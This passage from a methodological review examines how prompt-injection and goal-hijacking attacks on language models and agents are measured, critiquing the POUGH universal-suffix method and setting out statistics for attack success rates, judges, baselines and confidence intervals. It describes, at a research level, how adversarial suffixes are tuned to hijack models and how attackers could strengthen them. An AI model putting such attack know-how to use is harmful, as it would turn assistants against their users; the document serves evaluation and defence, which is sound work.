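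The 5% figure applies to a general assistant, because the test prompts cover many subjects. If the product were a chatbot that gives only health advice, the same suffix might hijack it most of the time. Tuning on a narrow set of prompts would then make sense, since the attacker could easily guess what users ask. The optimisation prompts need to be about as varied as the requests the attacker expects.

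### Is selecting for variety better than choosing at random?

The evidence for POUGH's selection rule is much weaker than the evidence against using near-duplicate prompts. The set it chose scored 92.6%, which is 8.3 points above the average of the five random sets but only 2.5 points above the best of them. If the selection made no difference, the chosen set would still have had a one-in-six chance of scoring highest. Huang and colleagues say that a random set may sometimes do as well or better.

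The other two ways of selecting prompts don't fit the claim that more variety helps. The set chosen for low variety scored 82.8%, which is within the range of the random sets and only 1.5 points below their average. Clustering groups similar prompts and takes one from each group, which should also produce a varied set, but the set it produced scored lower than every random set. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the prompts being hard to cluster by meaning. That may be true, though POUGH's own rule also depends on measuring differences in meaning.

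Even the least varied 50 prompts from a broad pool may be quite varied. Huang and colleagues report the average similarity between one randomly picked prompt and the rest of its set, which is 0.79 for the near-duplicates and 0.31 for the chosen set. The same figure for the random, low-variety and clustered sets would show whether the attack's success rises steadily with variety or levels off once the prompts are no longer near-duplicates. The results so far look more like levelling off.

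For this target, the search also reached 92.5% with neither selection nor ordering, so selecting and ordering the prompts added only 0.1 points. The results for all ten targets on Llama 2 give a fairer picture. The random-selection column shows averages over three runs, with the prompts sorted as in POUGH.

| Target sentence | Schedule alone | Random selection, sorted | Full POUGH |
|---|---|---|---|
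| Threatening | 92.5% | 90.1% | 92.6% |
| Bomb | 84.2% | 83.2% | 93.5% |
| Fraud | 86.3% | 88.9% | 94.4% |
| Virus | 82.8% | 95.8% | 97.3% |
| Murder | 88.7% | 72.3% | 92.8% |
| Phishing | 88.9% | 85.6% | 92.0% |
| Financial | 70.8% | 76.2% | 97.1% |
| Drug | 79.7% | 80.0% | 82.9% |
| Racism | 88.8% | 98.0% | 98.7% |
| Suicide | 91.9% | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Average | 85.5% | 86.2% | 93.4% |

Full POUGH has the highest rate for every target, which is the best evidence for its selection rule. Its average gain over random selection is 7.2 points. More than half of that comes from the "murder" and "financial" targets, where the gains are over 20 points. For five of the ten targets, the gain is less than three points.

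POUGH's selection doesn't depend on the target sentence, so all ten results come from the same 50 prompts and the comparisons aren't independent. If they were, ten wins out of ten would be very unlikely by chance. The wins are good evidence that these 50 prompts work well, but much weaker evidence that the rule would find an equally good set in another pool. An evaluator could check this by applying the rule to several pools, since Alpaca is large enough for about 50 separate pools of 1,000.

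The random result for the "threatening" target also looks odd. The table gives it as 90.1%, averaged over three runs, but elsewhere in the paper 90.1% is the best of five single runs, which average 84.3%. This could be a coincidence. If the researchers entered the best run by mistake, the table makes random selection look better than it was, which would disadvantage POUGH in the comparison.

The differences between the preprint and the final paper are more worrying. Six of POUGH's ten success rates are identical in the two versions, and the other four are higher in the final paper. "Fraud" rose from 85.7% to 94.4%, "phishing" from 85.0% to 92.0%, "financial" from 88.9% to 97.1% and "murder" from 92.0% to 92.8%. If the researchers reran only some of the searches, the new average may be too favourable. With the preprint's figures, POUGH would beat random selection on eight targets instead of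 ten, and its average lead would be 4.8 points instead of 7.2.

Each random set of prompts also had its own GCG search, and GCG picks some of its replacement tokens at random. The ten-point range among the five random sets therefore combines the effect of the prompts with randomness in the search. Running several searches on the same 50 prompts would separate the two. Counting successes on 1,000 test prompts gives a fairly precise success rate for one suffix, but not for the suffix that another search would produce.

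This uncertainty isn't a serious obstacle for an evaluator who wants a strong attack. A real attacker could draw five random sets of prompts, tune a suffix on each and keep the best, which in this case would have given about 90%. That takes five searches instead of one. The evaluator should choose the best suffix using a separate group of prompts, so that the test prompts don't influence the choice.

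### The number of prompts and the 80% threshold

The success rate also depends on how many prompts the attacker uses. For the "threatening" target, Huang and colleagues tried eight sizes:

| Optimisation prompts | ASR | Cost in prompt-steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.4% | 1,429 |
| 20 | 75.0% | 3,067 |
| 30 | 76.1% | 2,717 |
| 40 | 86.6% | 1,548 |
| 50 | 92.6% | 2,092 |
| 60 | 85.7% | 4,875 |
| 70 | 90.7% | 7,914 |
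| 80 | 88.2% | 6,064 |

Ten prompts are clearly too few here. From 40 onwards, the rate goes up and down without a clear trend, probably by chance. The preprint supports this explanation. In it, Huang and colleagues reported 87.0% for 20 prompts and 78.3% for 40, but in the final paper 40 prompts do better than 20. Between the two versions, the rate for 20 prompts fell by 12 points and the rate for 40 rose by more than eight. These changes are as large as POUGH's whole advantage over random selection for this target.

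Huang and colleagues chose 50 prompts partly because that size had the highest success rate in this test. The best of eight noisy results tends to be a lucky one, so 92.6% probably somewhat overestimates what POUGH would achieve if someone ran it again. The random sets had no such advantage, because the researchers picked the size using the results for the chosen prompts. The success rates for the other nine targets don't have this problem, because the researchers didn't use them to pick the size. Huang and colleagues say that 50 may not be the best size in general and that the question needs more work.

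The threshold for adding a prompt had an even larger effect. The final suffix worked on 24.7% of test prompts at a threshold of 10%, 46.3% at 50%, 72.9% at 70%, 92.6% at 80% and 93.0% at 90%. The 90% threshold took about one and a half times as long as the 80% one, so they chose 80%.

The threshold determines both when a new prompt is added and when the search stops. At 10%, the search can end as soon as the suffix works on five of the 50 prompts, so a low success rate is unsurprising. An evaluator would have to run every search for the same number of steps to find out whether adding prompts early is itself harmful. A tester who used POUGH's exact prompts but set the threshold to 70% might have concluded that the prompts were worse than random ones.

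A longer target sentence also made the search harder. With a 50-token threat instead of a 20-token one, POUGH reached 80.2% and needed about seven times as many prompt-steps. Fifty optimisation prompts may be enough for some targets but not others.

### Does the order matter?

The evidence for sorting the prompts concerns speed. On one fixed set of 50 prompts, Huang and colleagues compared POUGH's order with ten random orders, and POUGH's was the fastest. They also compared it with three random orders for each of two randomly picked targets:

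| Target | POUGH's order | Random orders |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 2,195 | 2,960; 3,453; 4,672 |
| Drug | 2,518 | 4,232; 12,112; 14,789 |

The figures are numbers of prompt-steps. If order made no difference, POUGH's order would come first in all three comparisons only about once in 176 times (11 × 4 × 4). The evidence for the ordering is better than the evidence for the selection rule, although it covers few targets. The paper doesn't report how often the suffixes from the random orders worked. In the ten-target table, sorted random prompts did about as well on average as the schedule alone, so sorting probably has little effect on the final success rate.

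Speed can still change the measured rate if the evaluator's budget is small. For the "drug" target, a limit of 5,000 prompt-steps would have been enough for POUGH's order and one of the random orders, but the other two searches would have ended before using all the prompts.

Sorting and selecting together don't always save time either. On average, the full method took 26% fewer prompt-steps than the schedule alone, but for the "bomb" target it took 23,478 instead of 4,672.

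### Other prompts and other models

Huang and colleagues also tested POUGH on questions from Quora, where its average success rate across the ten targets was 89.2%, compared with 93.4% on Alpaca. They take this as a sign that the method generalises to different prompts. But they report the resources used for the Quora searches separately, which suggests that they tuned new suffixes on Quora questions. If so, the result shows that POUGH can find a working suffix for a second collection, but not that a suffix tuned on Alpaca would work on Quora questions. An attacker who can't see the users' prompts needs to know whether suffixes transfer in this way. Testing the Alpaca suffixes on Quora questions would have answered this without any new searches.

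The table of Quora results also contains a mistake. Its row of costs for Alpaca repeats the figures for Vicuna from another table, although the success rates beside it are for Llama 2, so the comparison of costs between the two collections is unreliable.

The full method's average success rates on the other three models were 85.1% (Vicuna), 81.3% (Mistral) and 80.9% (Guanaco). The paper doesn't report random-selection results for these models, so we can't tell whether selecting prompts helped on them. Vicuna is a retrained version of Llama 2, and Guanaco comes from the original LLaMA, so three of the four models are closely related.

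Nobody appears to have published a replication of POUGH or a test of its selection rule on newer models. All the evidence that choosing varied prompts beats choosing random ones comes from one research group and one 2023 model.

### Related tests on newer models

The closest test of the schedule is in *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (Dinh Ho, Islam and colleagues, 2026), which studies whether a suffix can make a model answer from a document rather than from its own knowledge. In one example, a passage says that the BBC develops macOS. The model normally still answers Apple, but it answers BBC when a tuned suffix of 20 tokens is added to the end of the passage. This isn't goal hijacking, because the user still gets an answer to their question. The search for a suffix is very similar, though, and in one version they search for a single suffix that works on many passages.

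They ran that search in two ways. One started with a single passage and added another from a list of 120 whenever the suffix worked on all the passages in use. The other used 20 passages from the beginning. Both ran for 500 steps.

| Model | Passages reached when adding one by one | ASR on new passages, one by one | ASR on new passages, 20 at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49 | 97.7% | 96.9% |
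| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 14 | 81.9% | 85.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3 | 80.0% | 90.8% |

Here, ASR is the share of new passages whose false claim the model repeated as its answer. The difference for Llama is one passage out of 131. On Mistral and Gemma, the one-by-one search got stuck, and using all 20 passages from the start worked better, by six passages out of 149 on Mistral and seven out of 65 on Gemma. These are single runs, and the number of passages varied along with the schedule, so they don't settle which schedule is better. But they show that adding prompts gradually can fail badly to bring variety into the search.

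Dinh Ho and colleagues blame the stalls on the rule for when to add a passage. The rule requires success on every passage in use, and success is judged only by the first token of the answer, so a correct answer can count as a failure. POUGH's 80% rule might have helped Mistral, which got stuck with more than a dozen passages. It would not have helped Gemma, because 80% of three or four passages rounds up to all of them. Limiting the number of steps before the next passage is added would prevent both stalls.

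A suffix tuned on only three passages reached 80% on new passages with Gemma, whereas Huang and colleagues reached 46.4% on Llama 2 after tuning on ten varied prompts. The difference in tasks probably explains the gap. A plain instruction to trust the document worked on every new passage with Gemma, so the suffix only had to trigger something the model already does readily. Making a model print an unrelated threat after any request is harder and seems to need more examples.

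Another of their experiments separates the effect of different inputs from the effect of a longer search. Some suffixes made the model give the false answer once, but not when the user repeated the question. The researchers continued the search for 150 more steps on these cases, tuning the suffix either on the first answer alone or on both answers. Llama then gave the false answer again in 14.6% of cases when the suffix was tuned on the first answer, and in 95.8% when it was tuned on both. The figures were 40.0% and 96.0% for Gemma, and 52.6% and 76.3% for Mistral. There were only 25 to 48 cases per model, but the differences for Llama and Gemma are very large. If a suffix fails on a kind of input that the search didn't include, more steps on the old inputs may not help.

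How much a suffix carries over to new questions also depends on the model. When the researchers tuned on a single question, the planted fact carried over to related questions, such as which country the developer of macOS is based in, 16.3% of the time on Llama and 76.5% on Gemma. When they added five or six related questions to the search, the rates on held-out questions rose to 68.4% on Llama and 87.8% on Gemma. An evaluator who tuned on one question and compared the two models would mostly be measuring how well the suffixes carry over.

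A suffix may also become universal without being tuned on varied prompts. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) describes a search that uses a single harmful request but also rewards the suffix for dominating the model's attention, which is how the model weighs different parts of its input. "Hijackers" in the title refers to this dominance, not to diverting the model from a user's task. The resulting suffixes were on average 1.1 to 5 times as universal as those from ordinary GCG on one request. Given the same computing budget as a search over several requests, the method produced more than one suffix that beat the single suffix from that search. If something similar works for goal hijacking, the 0.6% that Huang and colleagues measured for suffixes tuned to one prompt results from both their loss function and their choice of prompts.

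Many researchers still don't select optimisation prompts. *Sockpuppetting* optimised its universal suffixes on the first 25 requests in AdvBench, a standard list of 520 harmful requests, and tested them on the next 100 and then on all the remaining 495. The models included Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Taking the first 25 is easy to reproduce and prevents researchers from picking favourable prompts, but the variety of the prompts then depends on the order of the list. Shuffling the list with a published random seed would be just as reproducible, and repeating the search on a few different shuffles would show how much the choice of prompts affects the results.

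It is hard to learn much about such choices from existing papers, as Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) explain in *TROPT*. Papers regularly report that new search methods improve on older ones, but each paper uses different models and settings and often adds other changes, such as a new loss. Ben-Tov and Sharif's software splits a search into four parts (the model, the loss, the search algorithm and the inputs), so that a researcher can change one and keep the rest fixed. They use it mainly to compare search algorithms, but a researcher could equally use it to compare sets of prompts while keeping the algorithm fixed.

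A useful replication of POUGH could be small. A researcher could draw five separate pools from Alpaca, take one varied set and one random set from each, run two searches on every set and test all 20 suffixes on the same prompts. At the speeds that Huang and colleagues report, this would take about five days on one A100 for a model the size of Llama 2 and a single target sentence.

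## Scoring the attempts and estimating the error

Testing those 20 suffixes would give 20 success rates. To interpret them, the researcher would need a rule for recognising a hijack and an estimate of how much the rates could differ by chance.

### Five ways to recognise a hijack

Evaluators mostly use one of five checks to decide whether a hijack succeeded. All five can miss real hijacks, and most can also count outputs that are not hijacks.

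| Success check | What counts as a hijack | Hijacks it misses | What it may wrongly count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The output is the attacker's sentence | The same sentence with one word changed | Almost nothing |
| Marker string | The output contains a chosen word | A reply that obeys without using the word | A reply that quotes the injected text in order to reject it |
| Model as judge | Another model decides that the output does what the attacker asked | Hijacks that the judge misreads | Harmless replies that the judge misreads |
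| Matching tool call | The agent calls a particular tool with particular arguments | The same harm done with a different tool | A call that has no effect |
| Changed environment | The simulated inbox, account or file ends up as the attacker wanted | Attempts that fail for technical reasons, and damage that the check doesn't look for | A change that the user also wanted |

Huang and colleagues scored attempts by exact match, which takes little compute and requires no judgement. But if the model changed one word of the false security warning, the attack would score zero even though the user would be just as misled.

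Peng and colleagues found the marker check in SEP unreliable. They still use the marker to find candidates, but then ask two language models three times each whether the reply is a hijack, and count it only if all six answers are yes. This removes replies that merely mention the marker word. It cannot recover hijacks in which the word is missing, and it may reject some real ones. If each answer had an independent 95% chance of being yes for a real hijack, all six would be yes only 74% of the time. Repeated answers from the same model tend to agree, so the loss is probably smaller.

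The check can also limit which goals a benchmark includes. NTBench's check on tool calls ignores free text, such as the body of a message, so Gong and colleagues told the model that proposed goals to avoid any that change only free text. This part of NTBench therefore doesn't cover an attacker who only wants to change what a message says.

Two checks can give very different results for the same runs. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested combinations of defences on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash. One measure counts runs in which the agent achieved the attacker's exact goal. Another also counts every run in which the agent called a tool that can change something, such as sending a message or editing a file. With one pair of defences, the first measure was 0.4% and the second was 47.9%. The second measure can reveal partial attacks that the first misses, but it is not a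 hijacking rate because it includes changes that the user asked for.

To see why different checks make two prompt sets incomparable, let r be the true hijacking rate, s the share of real hijacks that the check recognises, and f the share of other outputs that it wrongly counts. The measured rate is

m = s·r + f·(1 − r).

Suppose the true rate is 20% on both sets. An exact-match check with s = 60% and f = 0 gives a measured rate of 12% on the first set, while a marker check with s = 95% and f = 10% gives 27% on the second. A reader might conclude that the second set is harder for the model, when only the check differs. The evaluator can avoid this by scoring both sets with the same check, or by running both checks on a shared sample to see how their results differ.

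Naming the benchmark does not always tell a reader how a paper decided whether an attack succeeded. Peng and colleagues describe an AgentDojo attack as successful if the agent calls the malicious tool. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen and colleagues describe functions that verify whether the agent completed the attacker's task. The two descriptions may refer to the same code, but a reader can't be sure.

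### How reliable is a model as judge?

NTBench uses GPT-5.6 Luna as its judge for text. The judge receives the attacker's task and the model's response, and answers yes or no to whether the response completes the task. Gong and colleagues tested the judge by comparing its answers with the majority vote of three experts, who independently labeled 300 responses.

| Attack goal | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | F1 |
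|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 91.0% | 0.78 | 83.6% |
| Near, incorrect | 92.0% | 0.81 | 86.7% |
| Near, harmful | 93.0% | 0.85 | 89.9% |

Agreement alone can mislead when hijacks are rare. If only 5% of responses were hijacks, a judge that always answered no would agree with the experts 95% of the time. Kappa corrects for this. With observed agreement pₒ and the agreement pₑ expected by chance,

kappa = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

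so the judge that always answers no would score zero. By the usual standards, values around 0.8 are good.

It is less clear how the judge's mistakes affect the success rates. F1 is 2T / (2T + D), where T is the number of hijacks on which the judge and experts agree and D is the number of disagreements. For fixed goals, they disagreed on 9 of 100 responses and F1 was 83.6%, so T is 23. But in the full test, only about 1% of attempts with fixed goals succeeded, averaged over the seven models, so the audited responses must have contained a far higher share of hijacks, although the paper describes them as a random sample from each dataset. Including extra hijacks is sensible, since 100 typical responses would contain about one, but it means we can't use the agreement rate to work out how many of the few measured successes are real.

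For incorrect near goals, the same calculation gives 26 agreed hijacks, 66 agreed failures and 8 disagreements. The paper doesn't report how many of the 8 were missed hijacks and how many were false positives. Solving the formula for the true rate gives r = (m − f) / (s − f). We can apply this to GPT-5.6 Sol's measured rate of 15.9% per attempt.

| The 8 disagreements | s | f | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
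| All missed hijacks | 76.5% | 0% | 20.8% |
| Half of each | 86.7% | 5.7% | 12.6% |
| All false hijacks | 100% | 10.8% | 5.7% |

The scenario in the last row is unlikely. If the judge wrongly counted 10.8% of failed attempts as successes, Gemini 3.7 Flash would have a measured success rate of at least 10.8%, but its measured rate is 3.7%. Reporting the two kinds of disagreement separately would narrow the range for GPT-5.6 Sol.

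The experts separately checked a sample of NTBench's goals and found between 86.7% and 98.0% valid in each group. These percentages are also estimates, and with 150 goals sampled per group, the 95% interval for the lowest runs from 80.3% to 91.2%.

Some evaluators check their judge with other models instead of people. For *MemForm*, a benchmark of attacks on agents' long-term memory, Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) had two other models repeat 336 judgements, and these agreed with the main judge 94.9% and 92.9% of the time. Pan and colleagues present this as evidence of consistency, not accuracy, because all three models could make the same mistakes. A small sample labelled by people would help detect them.

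### Subtracting what happens without an attack

Models sometimes do what the attacker wants without being attacked, as GPT-4o did when it approved 27% of the untouched code changes in LongPIBench. Defences can change how often this happens. Liu and colleagues found that, without an attack, Llama 3.1 8B gave very high scores to 3% of the synthetic papers, while Meta-SecAlign 8B did so for 15%. A simpler defence, which adds a protective instruction to the prompt, raised the approval rate for code changes from 13% to 29%. An evaluator therefore needs to test every defence without an attack, as well as the undefended model.

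The simplest correction is to subtract the deviation rate without an attack from the rate with one. Gong and colleagues instead exclude individual cases where the deviation also appears without the attack. The two methods give the same result if the model always gives the same answer to the same input and the attack never prevents a deviation that would have happened without it.

Subtraction and case-by-case comparison can give very different results when a model answers randomly. Suppose a model approves any code change with a probability of 27%, and the attack has no effect. Subtracting the approval rate without the attack from the rate with it gives zero on average. The case-by-case method counts every change that the model happens to approve under attack but not without it, which is 0.27 × 0.73, or about 20% of cases.

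Chance successes are unlikely to be a serious problem for NTBench, because a model will rarely produce one specific error without being attacked. Gong and colleagues removed most of the randomness where they could by setting the temperature to zero, but Claude Opus 5 doesn't accept this setting, and Kimi K3 requires a temperature of 1. An evaluator can measure how often chance successes occur by making a second attack-free run and scoring it as if it were an attack, since any "successes" in that run are due to chance.

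### Was the user's task still done?

The *DefenseComposer* results show why a low attack success rate should be reported with a second figure. Each row of the table covers 40 runs without an attack and 240 with one.

| Defences | User's task done, no attack | User's task done, under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 63.8% | 13.3% |
| Delimiters and ToolFilter | 77.5% | 75.0% | 0.4% |
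| TaskShield and CommandSans | 50.0% | 46.3% | 0.0% |
| Spotlighting, PromptArmor, TaskShield and CommandSans | 5.0% | 7.1% | 0.0% |

The four defences together had a slightly lower ASR than the pair in the second row, but the difference was one successful attack in 240 runs. The agent completed 31 of 40 ordinary tasks with the pair and only 2 with all four. When the researchers wrote new attacks for each combination, both had an ASR of 8.0%.

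With all four defences in place, most failures came from the defences interfering with one another or with the agent's tools. In a related test, Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text, added its marker to a file's ID, so the agent could no longer find the file. After the researchers repaired one such conflict among the four defences, the agent completed 35.0% of tasks, and the success rate of the original attacks stayed at 0.0%.

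The user's task and the attacker's task can each succeed or fail, which gives four possible outcomes, and the two success rates alone don't determine how common each outcome is. In *Learning to Inject*, the "important instructions" template hijacked Gemini 2.5 Flash in 23.6% of cases, and the agent completed the user's task in 27.1%. The agent therefore did neither in at least 49% of cases, but it already failed at about half the tasks without an attack. A table of all four outcomes would show how often a hijacked agent still completed the user's task, in which case the user might not notice anything wrong.

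An attack can seem to improve the agent's work. GPT-5 nano completed 90.2% of the user's tasks under the trained attack in *Learning to Inject*, compared with 80.4% without an attack. Chen and colleagues attribute this to their training method, which rewards attacks that leave the user's task intact. Selection probably contributes too, because the search could keep the best of up to 260 attempts per case, while the baseline appears to come from ordinary runs. A fairer baseline would keep the best of the same number of runs without an attack.

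### Which cases belong in the denominator

Pan and colleagues calculate the attack success rate only on questions that the agent answers correctly both with no memory and with untampered memory. This keeps them from blaming the attack for mistakes the agent makes anyway. When agents answered in their own words, the attacks succeeded on 65.0% of these questions for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 61.9% for Qwen3.8-Flash. If the denominator includes all the questions, the rates are 37.2% and 42.1%, which reverses the ranking and makes DeepSeek look safer.

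Both denominators are valid. The first gives the risk to behaviour that would otherwise be correct, but the set of questions then differs between the models. The second uses the same questions for both models but counts the excluded ones as failed attacks, even though Pan and colleagues did not determine how the attack affected them.

Runs with no usable output raise the same problem. *DefenseComposer* reports no successful attacks in the scored runs of its experiment on repairing combinations of defences. Counting every attacked run with a missing output as a successful attack gives an attack success rate of 4.9% for the unrepaired combinations and 1.0% for the best repairs. This worst case is easy to calculate and shows how much the missing runs could affect the result.

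### How much can a small test show?

If an attack succeeds in a share p of n independent cases, the standard error of p is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n),

and the usual 95% interval is p ± 1.96 SE. This fails when no attack succeeds, because the standard error is then zero and the interval suggests that the model can't be hijacked. The Wilson interval avoids the problem. With z = 1.96, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

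If there are no successes, the upper end simplifies to z² / (n + z²). For 40 cases this is 3.84 / 43.84, or 8.8%, as *DefenseComposer* also reports. The upper end falls below 1% after 381 cases without a success, and below 0.1% after 3,838.

Small tests are much better at showing that an attack is possible than at measuring how often it works. In *DefenseComposer*, an automated search with up to five attempts per task beat the combination of four defences on 1 of 10 tasks. That one success shows that the combination doesn't stop every attack, but the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 1.8% to 40.4%.

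With the 100 synthetic documents in each part of LongPIBench, the interval extends up to 9.6 points on either side. Liu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions from small differences when the intervals overlap substantially.

### The error that more test prompts don't reduce

These intervals cover only the error from using a limited number of test cases. Huang and colleagues measured their 92.6% success rate on 1,000 test prompts, which gives a standard error of 0.8 points and a 95% interval of about 91% to 94%. But when they optimised suffixes on five random sets of prompts, the success rates had a standard deviation of 4.0 points, so the usual interval leaves out the larger source of error.

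If an evaluator averages the results of k suffixes, each tuned on a separate set of prompts, and tests them all on the same n prompts, the standard error is roughly

√(σ²/k + p(1 − p)/n),

where σ is the standard deviation between suffixes. The table assumes that σ is 4 points and p is 92.6%.

| Suffixes | Test prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 4.1 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 4.0 points |
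| 5 | 1,000 | 2.0 points |

Tuning four more suffixes halves the error, while using ten times as many test prompts barely reduces it. But five results give only a rough estimate of σ. If the success rates follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for σ runs from 2.4 to 11.5 points. Under the same assumption, a sixth random set would probably score between 72% and 96%, a range that includes the 92.6% from the carefully chosen prompts.

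### From one attempt to several

If every case had the same chance p of a hijack on each independent attempt, then

ASR@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For GPT-5.6 Sol on incorrect near goals, p is 15.9%, so the formula gives 40.5% for three attempts. Gong and colleagues observed 33.0%, and the observed rates for every other model in NTBench were also lower than the formula's.

| Model | One attempt | Three attempts, by the formula | Three attempts, observed |
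|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.7% | 10.7% | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.6% | 21.1% | 19.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 15.2% | 39.0% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.9% | 40.5% | 33.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 16.4% | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 17.8% | 44.5% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27.1% | 61.3% | 51.3% |

The formula overestimates because some cases are easier to hijack than others, as with the repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.6. The three attempts use three different instructions, but differences in the instructions' strength can't explain the overestimate. If one instruction worked on 47.7% of tasks and the other two never worked, the average would still be 15.9%, but ASR@3 would be 47.7%, more than the formula gives.

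The number of attempts can also change the ranking. GLM-5.3 looks slightly safer than GPT-5.6 Sol after one attempt and slightly less safe after three.

Extrapolating to more attempts than the evaluator made is risky. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the formula predicts 82% after ten attempts. If instead 46% of tasks are vulnerable, with a 35% chance of a hijack on each attempt, and the rest are immune, the prediction falls to 45%. A smooth spread of difficulty (a beta distribution) gives 55%. Both alternatives match the two observed figures. Only more attempts could show which of the three predictions is closest.

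### Why more variants give a higher rate

Adding variants of an attack can't lower a rate that counts a case when any of them succeeds, so a benchmark with ten variants per case will tend to give a higher rate than one with three, even if the variants are no stronger. To compare them, the evaluator can estimate what three variants would have achieved. If c of the V variants succeed on a case, the chance that a random choice of k includes at least one success is

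1 − C(V − c, k) / C(V, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two successes among ten variants, a random three would include a success 53% of the time. Averaging this over all cases gives the estimated rate for three variants.

Scoring errors also accumulate with repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attempts as hijacks, and its errors are independent, a model that nobody can hijack would have a measured ASR of 3% after three attempts, 10% after ten and 87% after 200.

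This makes the strict rule of Peng and colleagues easier to understand. They gave PISmith, a method that trains a language model to write attacks, ten attempts at each of 1,024 cases. At least one attempt succeeded in 94.0% of cases against Meta-SecAlign and 9.0% against their own defence, SecOPD. A judge that wrongly counted just under 1% of failed attempts as successes could have produced the whole 9.0%. Requiring six yes answers makes that unlikely, though it may also miss some real hijacks.

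### Attempts that resemble one another

The formulas for the standard error assume independent cases, but benchmarks often reuse the same task with several attacks. If m attempts share a task and their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

In NTBench, the single-attempt rate for GPT-5.6 Sol is an average over 4,197 attempts, three for each of 1,399 tasks. If the attempts were independent, the standard error would be 0.56 percentage points. But the one-attempt and three-attempt rates suggest a correlation of roughly 0.25 between attempts on the same task, which raises the standard error to about 0.7 points.

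This matters more in a small test with many attacks per task. *DefenseComposer* used six kinds of attack, with 40 runs each. If no attack succeeds, the upper end of the Wilson interval is 1.6% when all 240 runs are independent. It rises to 8.8% if the six kinds of attack use the same 40 tasks and always give the same result on a given task.

The bootstrap can account for this dependence without an estimate of ρ. The evaluator randomly draws whole groups of related cases, with repeats allowed, until there are as many groups as in the original set, and then recalculates the ASR. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Drawing single attempts instead would break up the groups and make the interval too narrow.

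Pan and colleagues resample 10,000 times, drawing whole benchmark cases so that questions from the same case stay together. But MemForm's scenarios fall into 235 families, and most families supply cases for several of its five types of attack. This probably matters little for a single type of attack, since there seems to be about one case per family, judging by the number of cases. The average over all five types combines related cases, so its interval may be too narrow, and resampling whole families would be safer. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash with multiple-choice answers, that average is 58.8%, with an interval from 55.9% to 61.8%.

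### Comparing two models on the same cases

When two models face the same cases, a paired test is usually more precise than comparing their overall rates. McNemar's test ignores the cases on which both models gave the same result. If b cases hijack only model A and c cases hijack only model B, it calculates

(b − c)² / (b + c).

If the models are equally vulnerable, this will exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, provided that b + c isn't very small.

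Suppose an attack hijacks model A on 80 of 400 cases and model B on 60. If 50 cases hijack both models, then 30 hijack only A (b) and 10 hijack only B (c). The test statistic is 10, which is strong evidence that A is more vulnerable. If only 12 cases hijack both, b is 68 and c is 48, and the statistic is 3.4, which is inconclusive. The overall rates are 20% and 15% either way, so readers can run this test only if the evaluator publishes the result of every case.

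In *Learning to Inject*, Chen and colleagues use McNemar's test to compare attacks on the same model, and the test works equally well for comparing models. Both models must be tested on the same cases, so an evaluator who filters the cases separately for each model should compare the models only on the cases that remain for both. If the cases come in groups, the evaluator can instead bootstrap the difference between the two models' rates by resampling whole groups.

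Comparing many models also produces false alarms. Seven models form 21 pairs, so even if all seven were equally vulnerable, the evaluator would expect about one pair to differ at the usual 5% threshold. The evaluator can require stronger evidence for each pair or decide in advance which comparisons matter.

### A reporting checklist

Besides the details of the prompts and the search, a report of an attack success rate should include:

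- the exact success check, with the judge's name and instructions if the judge is a model
- an audit by people that lists missed hijacks and false hijacks separately
- the rate at which the attacker's outcome occurs without an attack, for every model and defence
- how often the user's task succeeded with and without an attack, and how often both tasks succeeded
- the number of successes and cases, along with the treatment of missing outputs
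- the single-attempt rate beside any ASR@k, and what counts as an attempt
- the number of separately tuned attacks, and how much their success rates varied
- a 95% interval, and the unit that it treats as independent
- the result of every case, so that others can make paired comparisons
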